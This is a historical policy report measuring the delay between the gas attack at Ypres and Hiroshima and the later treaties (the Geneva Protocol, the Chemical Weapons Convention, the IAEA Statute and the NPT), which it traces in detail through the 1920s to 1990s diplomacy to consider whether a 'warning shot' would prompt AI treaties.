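# The delay between weapons disasters and binding treaties, and what it implies for AI

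## How to measure the delay between a disaster and a treaty

In arms control treaties, states accept legal limits on the weapons they may use, make or hold. Several of the best known cover weapons that had already killed people on a large scale. On 22 April 1915, during the First World War, German troops released chlorine gas near the Belgian town of Ypres. In 1925, states signed the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas in war. In 1993, they began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans possessing chemical weapons. On 6 August 1945, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material to detect any diversion to weapons, was established in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more countries, opened for signature in 1968.

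How long did states take to accept binding treaties after seeing the effects of gas and atomic bombs, and is the answer any guide to artificial intelligence? The history matters for AI because one possible view is that governments will accept binding rules only after a warning shot, an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger plain to them and the public. Waiting for such an event looks less reckless if treaties tend to follow quickly, but much worse if they take decades or come about for other reasons.

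In this report, "lag" means the time from the first large demonstration of a weapon's or technology's harm to a stated treaty milestone, such as signature or ratification. The milestone must be stated because milestones for the same treaty can be decades apart. For example, the United States signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1975.

### When a treaty binds a state

A binding treaty creates legal duties for the states that have joined it, unlike a voluntary pledge. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the rules for treaties, defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A "protocol" or a "statute" can therefore be as binding as an agreement called a "treaty". According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the test is whether the parties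 intended to create legal rights and duties. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they did not, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. By signing, it endorses the text and shows that it is willing to proceed. If the treaty also requires ratification, as all four treaties here do, signature alone does not bind the state to the treaty's rules. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* notes that a signatory must nonetheless refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, after its government has obtained any approval domestic law requires and passed any necessary legislation. A state that never signed can often join by accession,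 which has the same legal effect as ratification. In either case, the state sends its ratification or accession document to the depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty's records.

Entry into force is the date on which a treaty takes legal effect. Many treaties take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them. The IAEA's founding Statute, for example, took effect when 26 countries had ratified it, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017). The Geneva Protocol had no such threshold. Its text, reproduced in Refworld's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*, binds each signatory from the day it deposits its ratification, but only toward other states that have deposited theirs.

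States can also limit their obligations when they join a treaty by making a statement called a reservation. Many governments attached one to the Geneva Protocol, and the FAS copy of the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* sorts them by type. Under the two most common reservations, the Protocol applied only towards other parties and lapsed towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke it. The United States and the Netherlands kept a narrower right to retaliate in kind with chemical agents only. Israel's reservation, which the *United Nations Treaty Series* (1971) prints in full, went further than most because the Protocol would lapse even if irregular groups or individuals operating from the enemy's territory violated it. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, the practical result was in general a ban on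 using such weapons first.

The largest difference between the two gas treaties is that the Geneva Protocol bans only use, while the Chemical Weapons Convention also bans possession. A ban on use leaves states free to make and store the weapon, whereas a ban on possession forbids making, holding or transferring it and usually obliges states to destroy their stocks. The historian Jean Pascal Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes the Protocol as a contract among the parties, under which a state attacked with gas could lawfully reply with gas. A government that wanted to keep that option had good reason to hold a stockpile. The Chemical Weapons Convention removes the option, because each member separately commits "never under any circumstances" to use or possess the weapons, whatever others do. Most parties to the Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting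 the later treaties.

A ban on possession is also harder to check than a ban on use, because a gas attack is usually obvious to its victims, while a hidden store of shells can go unnoticed for years. Verification covers the declarations, measurements and inspections by which states check that others comply. The Geneva Protocol has no verification provisions, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has provisions that the UN disarmament office, UNODA, calls stringent in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*. For nuclear material the equivalent is safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection.

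### The dates

The intervals in the table start from the chlorine attack at Ypres for the chemical treaties and from Hiroshima for the nuclear ones, and are rounded to the nearest month.

| Milestone | Date | Time elapsed | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From Ypres, 22 April 1915** | | | |
| Geneva Protocol signed | 17 June 1925 | 10 years 2 months | No use in war |
| Geneva Protocol in force | 8 February 1928 | 12 years 10 months | No use in war |
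| Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature | 13 January 1993 | 77 years 9 months | No use or possession; destruction of stocks |
| Chemical Weapons Convention in force | 29 April 1997 | 82 years | No use or possession; destruction of stocks |
| **From Hiroshima, 6 August 1945** | | | |
| IAEA Statute in force | 29 July 1957 | 12 years | No military use of the agency's assistance |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature | 1 July 1968 | 22 years 11 months | No spread to further states |
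| Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | 5 March 1970 | 24 years 7 months | No spread to further states |

The dates come from bodies with direct responsibility for the treaties. UNODA's *1925 Geneva Protocol* gives both dates for the Protocol. OPCW (2018) gives those for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW implements. The IAEA's *Statute* page confirms the July 1957 date. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives the last two dates; the United States is one of that treaty's three depositaries.

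The measured delays would barely change if they ended when negotiators settled the text instead of at signature. Negotiators settled the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 June 1968, about three weeks before it opened for signature, and that of the Chemical Weapons Convention four months before. The time from signature to entry into force was longer and varied: nine months for the IAEA Statute, 20 months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, over two and a half years for the Geneva Protocol and more than four years for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

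The 12 years to the IAEA Statute and the 82 years to the Chemical Weapons Convention are not directly comparable because, as the table's last column shows, the two treaties do different things. The Statute set up an agency and did not limit nuclear arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans possession for most of its members but not all. According to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1 July 1968)*, a summary by the research centre CVCE, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 must not pass on the technology, and all others undertake not to make or seek the weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to destroy the chemical weapons it has, and no nuclear treaty in the table imposes an equivalent duty.

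### Moving the start and the finish

The length of the delay before the Geneva Protocol depends heavily on the starting date. In a longer working paper, also called *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), Zanders asks why the world took "almost seven years" to turn its revulsion at gas into a global ban. That figure fits a count from the armistice of 11 November 1918, which came 6 years and 7 months before the protocol was signed. Counting from the gas attack at Ypres in 1915 gives more than 10 years. Both starting dates are defensible. Governments could see what gas did once it was used at Ypres, but they then spent three and a half years fighting each other and were unlikely to agree on a treaty during the war. The armistice is therefore a fairer starting date for judging how quickly diplomats worked, but the 1915 date matters more to people living under the threat of the weapon.

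The choice of starting date can reverse a comparison. Measured from the first large-scale use of each weapon, the Geneva Protocol took about ten months longer to enter into force than the IAEA Statute. Measured from the end of each war, the Protocol took 9 years and 3 months, while the Statute took nearly 12 years. The later starting date hardly shortens the nuclear delay because Japan surrendered within weeks of Hiroshima.

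The end date is as open to choice as the start date. In 1919, four years after Ypres, the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make, hold or import chemical weapons. This binding ban on possession came more than seventy years before the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it applied to only one defeated country. In February 1922, less than seven years after Ypres, five powers signed a treaty in Washington that outlawed gas warfare, but France never ratified it and it never took effect. An analyst can therefore get a short delay by counting to 1919 or 1922, or a long one by counting to 1997, when the Convention took effect.

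Zanders calls 8 February 1928 the "designated" day of the Protocol's general entry into force, but only three states had joined by then: France, Liberia and Venezuela, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, in *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*. (Zanders writes that twelve more states signed and ratified before that day, but the deposit dates do not support this.) The Protocol applied only between states that had joined, so France's promise not to use gas covered only Liberia and Venezuela at that point.

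Germany joined on 25 April 1929, so the Protocol first applied between France and Germany 14 years and 3 days after Ypres. Britain followed in April 1930. Hansard's *Gas Warfare (Geneva Protocol)* includes a list that the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, gave Parliament in June 1937. Seven signatories on it, including the United States and Japan, had still not ratified. Japan ratified in May 1970, 55 years after Ypres. The United States deposited its ratification on 10 April 1975, 12 days before the 60th anniversary of the attack.

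The Chemical Weapons Convention began with far more members, taking effect for 87 states on its first day, by a count of the OPCW's list. Even so, Russia became a member only in December 1997, Iraq in 2009 and Syria in 2013. Israel signed in 1993 but had not ratified by June 2018, the date of the list. For states that have not joined, the delay is still growing. Using a single date for the treaty leaves out these differences, and the states that join late may be the ones whose restraint matters most.

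The start of the delay could be harder to date for AI than it was for gas. The chlorine attack at Ypres had a clear date, place and culprit. Harm from AI systems might instead build up over many incidents, and governments might disagree about which of them demonstrated the danger, or whether any did. A forecast that a treaty will come "ten years after the disaster" means little unless the forecaster specifies which event starts the count, which milestone ends it and which states must have joined.

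### Why the gap does not show a cause

Even if everyone accepted the dates in the table, they would establish only that the treaty came after the disaster. The 82 years from Ypres to the Chemical Weapons Convention's entry into force included a second world war, the Cold War and the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s, in which Iraq used gas. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* (2024) dates the start of negotiations to 1980, which would make the interval to signature about 13 years. If governments were reacting mainly to events of their own time, the 78 years from Ypres to signature is a misleading measure of how long they took to react.

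The shorter interval before the Geneva Protocol is more suggestive of a link between disaster and treaty, though here too other factors contributed. Zanders identifies three factors that brought chemical weapons before the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations: public opinion, the awkward precedent of a ban on Germany alone, and the unfinished Washington treaty. Public opinion is the most obvious way the memory of the trenches could have influenced the diplomats, but public alarm was partly about the future. In 1921 the British politician Lord Robert Cecil, who sat at the League for South Africa, warned of aircraft dropping poison bombs on whole civilian populations, a different kind of attack from the one at Ypres.

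The idea of banning gas weapons predates Ypres. States had agreed a declaration against asphyxiating gases at The Hague in 1899, before anyone had used them as a weapon. The Protocol, signed ten years after Ypres, also forbids bacteriological warfare, although the First World War had produced only some acts of sabotage with cultivated bacteria and nothing resembling the gas attacks. A large disaster involving germ weapons was therefore not necessary for a ban on them, though it is hard to imagine the Protocol including that ban if it had not also banned gas.

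The nuclear case is similarly ambiguous. The preamble of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968)*, in the copy published by Bulgaria's nuclear regulator (BNRA), opens with the devastation that a nuclear war "would" bring and the belief that the spread of the weapons would make such a war more likely. The stated worry is a war that had not happened. Diplomatic preambles are a poor record of motive, and Hiroshima surely helped the negotiators picture the devastation. But an event that helps people imagine a danger is a weaker cause of a treaty than one that drives them to sign it.

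The table also has a selection problem. It lists two disasters that treaties eventually followed, but omits disasters that led to no treaty and treaties that no disaster preceded. An average taken from such a list would make it seem that disasters normally lead to treaties and that treaties normally require a disaster. Judging whether a disaster caused an agreement requires knowing what governments were already proposing beforehand, how their positions changed afterwards, and whether comparable weapons that had caused no disaster were less likely to be restricted by treaty.

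## From the gas attack at Ypres to the Geneva Protocol, 1915 to 1928

### The 1899 ban on gas shells

Nobody had used gas shells in battle when states agreed to ban them, nearly sixteen years before the attack at Ypres. In 1898 Russia's foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muraviev, called for an international peace conference, which met at The Hague the following year. Many people expected it to promote disarmament. Russia wanted only to stop armaments from growing, according to Hawkins (1986) in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*. The 26 states that attended could not agree even on that limit. They did write down the customs of war, including an old rule against poison and poisoned weapons, and some of them signed a separate declaration on gas.

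The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treaty database, committed its parties not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Despite its title, it was a binding treaty that states had to ratify. It took effect on 4 September 1900, according to Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. It bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying if a state outside the agreement joined the fighting.

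Delegates adopted the rule against poison without discussion but argued at length over gas. Zanders traces the difference to a shift in language during the nineteenth century. "Poison" had come to mean natural substances and the murky practices of the past, while "asphyxiating gases" were products of modern chemistry, which some delegates thought might make war less cruel. The American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that no one could yet call the shells inhumane because no one had tried them, and that they might decide a war without causing needless suffering. The same objection applies to almost any rule made before the weapon exists, because only the harm a weapon does can show that it is inhumane.

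The United States refused to sign the declaration. Britain then refused too, arguing that there was no consensus without the Americans. Britain later joined, and Military Wiki's *Hague Convention of 1907* lists the United States as the only major power that never ratified it.

### Ypres and the war that followed

On 22 April 1915, German troops released 150 tons of chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the French trenches. The gas burned the lining of the soldiers' airways, and some of them choked to death (Carnegie Council, *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons*, 2018). The number of victims is uncertain. The ICRC's *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?*, an essay written in a personal capacity, puts it at more than 5,000 but gives no source.

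The 1899 declaration covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread harmful gas, so the attack at Ypres, which released gas from cylinders, fell outside its wording. The armies later moved on to gas shells. According to the Carnegie Council, first the Germans and then the Allies argued that a gas shell could also injure a soldier with its casing, so spreading gas was not its sole object.

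Better drafting might not have helped much. The Hague rule against poison, which states had renewed in 1907, had neither of these gaps, and it did not stop anyone from using gas. The declaration would also have lapsed under its own terms by 1917, when the United States entered the war.

Gas soon became an ordinary weapon. The Carnegie Council counts 124,000 tonnes of gas and 66 million shells used by the end of the war, and about one million casualties, of whom 90,000 died. Most of the deaths came from phosgene, which could leave a man without symptoms for hours before his lungs filled with fluid. Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in 1917, blistered the skin and rarely killed. By 1918, Zanders writes, soldiers at the front were always breathing at least a little gas and regarded it as one more nuisance, along with the rain, rats and shelling. Battlefield commanders could order gas bombardments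 on their own authority. When the ICRC appealed against gas in February 1918, both sides questioned its motives.

### The argument that gas was humane

After the war, defenders of gas cited British casualty figures. Britain officially listed 180,983 soldiers as gassed, of whom at most 6,062, or 3.3%, had died. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, on Zanders's website The Trench, gives these figures and a similar comparison from a 1935 American magazine. Of the American soldiers wounded by bullets or shrapnel, 24% had died, against 2% of those wounded by gas. The defenders reasoned that if a weapon's purpose is to put soldiers out of action, gas did so with fewer deaths than the alternatives.

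The figures left out the long-term effects of gas, for which nobody yet had statistics, and documents declassified much later showed that the official count had omitted whole categories of victims. The British death rate was also low partly because masks and training protected soldiers from the worst effects by 1918. The Carnegie Council's totals imply that about 9% of gas casualties across all armies died, nearly three times the British rate. Russia had 425,000 gas casualties, largely because its troops lacked protective equipment.

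A death rate also doesn't measure how much the survivors suffered, and opponents of gas concentrated on that suffering. They pointed as well to the civilians behind the lines whom drifting clouds had reached. Defenders cited the success of gas in colonial campaigns, but usually didn't mention that the people attacked had hardly any protection and could not retaliate.

People still made these arguments after the Geneva Protocol. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Chemical Warfare* (1936) likens the protests against gas to earlier protests against muskets, and counts Mahan among the "practical" delegates who had refused to give up gas. So when negotiators took up the issue in the early 1920s, the effects of gas were well known, but people still disputed whether using it was immoral.

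### A ban for Germany alone

The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on Germany in 1919, contained the first unqualified legal ban on possessing chemical weapons. Article 171 treated the use of poison gas as already prohibited and on that basis forbade Germany to manufacture or import it. Article 172 gave Germany three months from the treaty's entry into force to disclose how it had made its wartime explosives and toxic chemicals. The Allies accepted no such limits and kept their own gas programmes.

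The Allies' motives were partly commercial. Germany nearly monopolized world trade in dyes and pharmaceuticals, and the same industry had given it an advantage in gas for most of the war. In April 1919 Britain proposed that Germany hand over every chemical process behind its war materials, including plant drawings and research reports. President Woodrow Wilson suspected that the Europeans wanted trade secrets and opposed the plan, although the American chemical industry lobbied hard for it. The final text required disclosure but dropped the proposed inspections, so Zanders concludes that the Allies could never be certain they had learned everything. It is hard to separate revulsion at gas from fear of German industry and the wish to profit at its expense.

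Article 171 still mattered later, because diplomats could cite its opening words as evidence that a general ban already existed, though few of them wanted to at first. Britain raised the question of gas at the League of Nations in July 1920, and the League's Council consulted its military advisers, all serving officers. The advisers said that gas, if used only against combatants, was cruel but no more so than certain other common methods of war. They also thought limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in wartime.

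The League's Council condemned gas anyway. France had argued that the Council could go no further than existing law, but conceded that it had to express some opinion because the press knew the subject was on the agenda. Many delegates were reluctant on principle, because they believed the League existed to abolish war and so should not write rules for particular ways of fighting it.

### Washington, 1922

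The breakthrough came outside the League, at a conference on naval arms that President Warren Harding convened in Washington in November 1921. A subcommittee on chemical warfare, made up of experts from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan, reported on 6 January 1922. It proposed banning gas attacks on cities and other large groups of civilians but allowing unrestricted use of gas against armed forces.

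The experts' reasoning was serious. They argued that no country could safely renounce gas if an unscrupulous enemy might break the agreement and find it unprepared. High explosives also give off toxic fumes, so armies would find men dead from gas in the first battle and accuse each other of cheating. In their view, governments could not supervise research or restrict the manufacture of chemicals that had large and growing peacetime uses.

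The members from the United States, Britain and France, the countries that knew gas best, insisted most strongly that it resembled older weapons. This is some evidence against the idea that seeing a weapon's harm leads people to want a ban, although military specialists are not a neutral sample.

The American delegation then overruled its own experts. It read out a report from an advisory committee that Harding had chosen to represent prominent organisations and link the conference to the public. The committee wanted chemical warfare abolished and classed it with poisoning wells. The Navy's General Board also favoured a ban. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, offered a resolution stating that the civilised world had already condemned gas and that existing treaties already prohibited it, citing Article 171 in support. Under the resolution, the signatories accepted the prohibition and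 invited all other nations to do the same. Root did not address the subcommittee's arguments. The other four powers agreed the next day, and with small changes the resolution became Article V of a treaty on submarines and gas.

Root accepted that governments would break rules under the stress of war, but he believed public opinion would punish violations of a rule this clear. The Trench reproduces a passage in which Sir Robert Borden, the Canadian delegate, wrote that the rule would not stop countries from preparing for gas warfare and only reaffirmed existing law. He was right about the preparations, but whether there was any existing law to reaffirm became a serious problem three years later.

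All five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and four ratified it. France refused because of the clauses on submarines. It feared a resurgent Germany, had failed to obtain security guarantees from Britain and the United States, and would not accept the limits they wanted on its submarines. Without French ratification, the treaty and its ban on gas could not take effect, and the United States could not send other countries the promised invitation to join.

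Five Central American states, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua, put the substance of Article V into a convention of their own, which they signed in February 1923. It entered into force on 24 November 1924, nine years and seven months after Ypres and more than three years before the Geneva Protocol did. Its ban on use was binding, but none of the five was a chemical power.

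### The League's unpublished report

Smaller countries kept the subject under discussion in the League's Assembly, where every member had one vote. In 1922 Colombia suggested that the Assembly draft its own convention against gas. Norway opposed the idea because it thought humanity could abolish war but not make it humane.

Lord Robert Cecil looked for another approach. He first hoped scientists would publish their discoveries about poison gas, so that no country could gain an advantage from secrecy, but the League's committee on intellectual cooperation could suggest no way to persuade them. He then asked for a study of what chemical weapons would do in a future war. This moved the discussion of gas away from the laws of war, which so many delegates wanted to avoid, and toward the League's work on armaments and security.

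A special committee wrote to thirteen eminent chemists and bacteriologists, and eight replied. In its 1924 report, the committee judged it possible but unlikely that anyone would discover gases that attacked the body in wholly new ways. It found that nobody had worked out how to protect civilians, and warned that a hostile country with a large chemical industry could prepare secretly in ordinary factories and then launch a surprise attack. The experts saw little military use for germs at the time, because an epidemic could spread across borders and outlast the war, but advised governments to follow the research.

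The Assembly wanted the public to know all this, but the League never officially released the report, and Zanders knows of no country that published it. The report was therefore not the source of public alarm about gas in 1925. Diplomats, however, drew on it heavily when they met in Geneva the following spring.

### Six weeks in Geneva

The conference that produced the Geneva Protocol opened on 4 May 1925 to discuss the international arms trade rather than chemical weapons. States had signed an arms-trade convention in 1919, but the United States declined to ratify it and it never took effect. For this second attempt, the League had worked hard to bring the Americans in.

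On 7 May the head of the American delegation, Congressman Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting poison gas for use in war. He pointed out two difficulties with the proposal, and the delegates never overcame either.

One difficulty was dual use, since the compounds that armies used as weapons were often the same ones that factories used every day. The conference could list military and sporting guns in separate categories, but a similar list would not work for chemicals, because the distinction depended on what the buyer meant to do with them and chemists were constantly finding new compounds. The conference's military committee concluded that telling industrial chemicals from military ones was practically impossible.

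The other difficulty was that an export ban would affect countries unequally. Those with a chemical industry could go on making gas, but those without one could no longer buy it. These countries feared that they would have no means of retaliating against a gas attack. Poland was especially worried because the Soviet Union, with which it shared a border of some 1,500 kilometres, had refused to attend and would not be bound by the result.

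The draft convention also allowed governments to license exports only of weapons whose use international law did not prohibit, so the delegates needed to know whether it prohibited gas. Ten years after Ypres, their legal committee could not agree. Hungary's delegate thought Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles prohibited gas for every country that had joined the treaty. General Alberto de Marinis of Italy, whose government had signed the Washington treaty, held that international law contained no such ban.

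On 27 May the military committee recommended leaving the whole question to a special conference at a later date. But on 5 June the Swiss delegate, Colonel E. Lohner, urged the conference to go further, and Burton suggested that the more than forty states present turn Article V of the Washington treaty into a separate agreement, open to all. Burton added that if they failed to act, President Calvin Coolidge was ready to call a conference for the purpose. The delegates approved a final text on 10 June.

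They could move so fast partly because Root had done the drafting in 1922, and partly because a ban on use avoided the problem that had defeated the export ban. A rule that applied only when an army released chlorine at an enemy did not require anyone to distinguish industrial chlorine from military chlorine.

The final text also covered germ weapons, at Poland's insistence. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, who led the Polish delegation, had asked for this at the start, but the drafters left it out. On 8 June he warned in a long speech that germs were cheaper to produce than gas, easier to hide and impossible to confine to a battlefield. Burton had no instructions on the subject but accepted the amendment immediately, and no delegate objected.

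Zanders attributes Poland's interest to the typhus, cholera and influenza that had killed hundreds of thousands of people there during and after the war, and to rumours in the press of a Soviet germ-weapons programme. The Polish historian Andrzej Krajewski has suggested that Polish intelligence about Soviet experiments persuaded the Americans. That would explain Burton's quick agreement, but the content of any such intelligence is unknown, and many of the relevant Polish archives did not survive the Second World War.

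### Did horror produce the ban?

The League's newly digitised archives help explain the almost seven years that Zanders asks about. That delay is hard to reconcile with the usual account, in which the world saw what gas did in the trenches and outlawed it. The ICRC essay, for example, credits moral objections to chemical weapons with bringing about the Protocol.

The archives show that none of the former belligerents was in a hurry to give up gas, and gas was not on the League's original agenda. Chance also played a large part. Zanders argues that if the United States had ratified the 1919 arms-trade convention, the 1925 conference would never have met and the Protocol might not exist.

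Public feeling still made a difference at important moments. In 1920 the League's military advisers saw no special case against gas on the battlefield, but the Council condemned it with the press watching. In 1922 the experts in Washington wanted to legalise gas, and the American delegation used a committee representing the public to defeat them. Both decisions would be hard to explain if voters and newspapers had been indifferent. People who had lived through the war also had good reason to take seriously the writers on air power, such as the Italian general Giulio Douhet, who were by then advocating gas attacks from the air.

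Zanders's evidence therefore shows that horror was not enough to produce the ban, but not that the ban would have come without it. Diplomatic minutes record procedure and bargaining well, but they probably understate a feeling that all the delegates took for granted.

Root's text was ready on 6 January 1922, three years and two months after the armistice. Most of the remaining time before June 1925 was spent waiting for France to ratify and then finding another conference that could adopt the same words. Neither delay had much to do with how shocked people were by gas.

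### What the Protocol forbade

The Geneva Protocol is barely a page long. It bans the use in war of poisonous, asphyxiating and other gases, along with similar liquids, materials and devices, and it also bans bacteriological warfare. It closed the loopholes of 1899 by dropping the limit to projectiles whose sole object was to spread gas, so the ban covers gas released from cylinders as well as gas from shells or bombs. Naming poisonous and asphyxiating gases together also left less room to argue that modern chemicals were not poison.

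The Protocol banned only use and left out the export ban that Burton had originally proposed. It also bound its members only toward one another. Zanders notes that this left them free to use gas against a colony or an insurgent group, since neither could be a party.

When the Protocol took general effect in February 1928, its members could still keep all their gas shells. Several delegates in Geneva had argued that only a ban on production would remove the danger for everyone, but the conference had no mandate to negotiate one. According to Zanders, the delegates called their agreement a protocol rather than a treaty because they expected a general disarmament conference to deal with the weapons themselves.

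## From a ban on using chemical weapons to a ban on having them, 1928 to 1997

### A promise not to strike first

For many members, reservations had reduced the Geneva Protocol to little more than a promise not to use gas or germ weapons first. By August 1970 the Protocol had 85 parties, and 39 states had attached reservations, according to the State Department (1970). All but one of the 39 kept the right to retaliate with germ weapons as well as gas.

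Countries needed stockpiles to keep that option open. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each had reason to match the other, and their arsenals grew to many tens of thousands of tonnes, according to *The History of Chemical Warfare*, part of an online course by Nonproliferation E-Learning. Soviet officials disclosed in 1990 that their country held 40,000 tonnes, a quarter of it dating from the Second World War or earlier.

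### Why American ratification took until 1975

The United States had proposed the Protocol, but for fifty years it did not accept even this limited promise. In 1922 the Senate had unanimously approved the Washington treaty, which contained much the same ban on gas. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended the Protocol in 1926, but by then opponents were lobbying hard, according to *Geneva Protocol*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. The opponents included the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, the American Chemical Society and the American Legion, a veterans' organisation. Some of the Legion's members had lived through gas attacks, so experience of the weapon did not reliably turn people against it. The Senate did not vote on the Protocol, and President Harry Truman later withdrew it along with other dormant treaties.

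The Geneva Protocol came up again in 1952, during the Korean War, when the Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council to call on every member to ratify it. At the time, the Communist side was accusing the United States of germ warfare in Korea and refusing an international investigation. The American government would not give up any weapon of mass destruction without a disarmament agreement that had effective safeguards. The resolution failed, with one vote in favour and ten abstentions.

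By the late 1960s the main obstacle was Vietnam, where American forces used tear gas and sprayed herbicides such as Agent Orange to clear jungle cover. In 1966 Hungary told the General Assembly that the Protocol prohibited both. The United States replied that it covered neither non-toxic gases nor herbicides. The Swedish ambassador, Alva Myrdal, warned that allowing non-lethal gas in war could lead to the use of deadlier kinds, and said that police use against rioters was a separate matter. In December 1969 the Assembly backed the broad reading by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. Two months later Britain said it still regarded tear gas as prohibited, but argued that CS, a newer riot-control agent, was not harmful to people and so fell outside the ban.

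President Richard Nixon sent the Protocol back to the Senate in August 1970, on the understanding that it did not ban riot-control agents or herbicides. The Foreign Relations Committee now objected that this interpretation was too narrow. Its chairman, William Fulbright, wrote in April 1971 that many members would rather postpone ratification than accept that interpretation.

President Gerald Ford's administration broke the deadlock in December 1974 by keeping its legal interpretation of what the Protocol covered but renouncing, as a matter of policy, the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. It also renounced the first use of riot-control agents in war, except to save lives in defensive situations such as a prison-camp riot or the rescue of a downed aircrew. When the committee asked whether a later president could abandon the policy, Fred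 Ikle, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, conceded that there would be no formal legal obstacle but thought the political consequences would be severe. The committee unanimously approved the Protocol two days after Ikle testified, and the full Senate did the same on 16 December.

The argument during the last nine years of the delay was therefore over chemicals that the United States Army was using at the time. It had little to do with the kind of gas that killed soldiers at Ypres, because the United States had already said it would not use lethal gas first.

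### Gas attacks after 1928

Italy joined the Protocol in 1928 and broke it within eight years. Between October 1935 and May 1936 its forces used gas, mainly mustard gas dropped in bombs, against Ethiopian troops, who had almost no protection. Nobody made a proper count of the victims, but an often-repeated estimate is 15,000 casualties. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions on Italy for invading, but they did not cover oil. The League added no penalty for the gas and lifted the sanctions in July 1936.

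Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it. Its army used several kinds of gas in China from 1937, and extensively at the battle of Changde in late 1943. Chinese estimates put the casualties in the tens of thousands. In May 1938 the League's Council restated that international law condemned toxic gas and asked governments for information.

Between 1962 and 1970, observers reported some 40 gas attacks by Egypt, a party to the Protocol, during its intervention in Yemen's civil war. Estimates of the death toll reach about 1,500. The Red Cross investigated and voiced concern, Egypt denied the charge, and the United Nations took no effective action.

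Iraq's attacks on Iran were the most extensive use of chemical weapons since the First World War. They began in 1982 or earlier, became regular in late 1983 and included the first known use of nerve agents in combat. Nerve agents stop the body from controlling its muscles and can kill within minutes. Iran says the attacks injured tens of thousands of its people. From 1987 Iraq also gassed its own Kurdish population. In March 1988 it attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people by most estimates, nearly all civilians.

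In 1984, UN investigators confirmed that mustard gas and a nerve agent had been used against Iran, but the Security Council did not name Iraq as responsible until 1986 and never imposed sanctions over the attacks. Many governments, including several on the Council, preferred Iraq to revolutionary Iran and were supplying or financing the Iraqi side. Two months after Halabja, the Council condemned the use of chemical weapons and called on both sides to refrain, although Iran is not believed to have used any.

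The diplomatic response grew only after the ceasefire of August 1988. In September, President Ronald Reagan asked the parties to the Protocol to meet and reverse what he saw as a rapid loss of respect for the rules. Representatives of 149 states met in Paris in January 1989, reaffirmed the Protocol and condemned the use of chemical weapons, but did not name Iraq.

In each of these wars, the victims could not retaliate with chemical weapons, at least when the attacks began. The wars are also evidence against a simple rule that disasters lead to treaties. The attacks in Ethiopia, China and Yemen showed again what gas did to people without masks, but no new ban followed any of them within a decade.

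### Why Europe's armies held back in the Second World War

Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps, but neither it nor its enemies regularly used gas on the battlefields of Europe. Historians have offered several explanations.

One explanation is deterrence. All the main powers had gas and expected the others to retaliate with it, perhaps by bombing cities. President Franklin Roosevelt said in June 1943 that the United States would use such weapons only if its enemies did so first. Only Germany had nerve agents, but advisers told its leaders that the Allies probably had them too. Civil defence also discouraged attacks, because gas was likely to do less harm to people with masks and shelters.

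Another explanation is that gas did not suit the war that generals wanted to fight. Moss (2001) notes in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* that advocates of fast armoured warfare tend to regard chemical weapons as little more than a nuisance. Mustard gas can linger for days on ground that an advancing army needs to cross.

The third explanation is the ban itself, reinforced by public disgust. In the same statement, Roosevelt described gas as "outlawed by the general opinion of civilized mankind". The United States had not ratified the Protocol, so any restraint the ban imposed on it came from opinion rather than a treaty duty.

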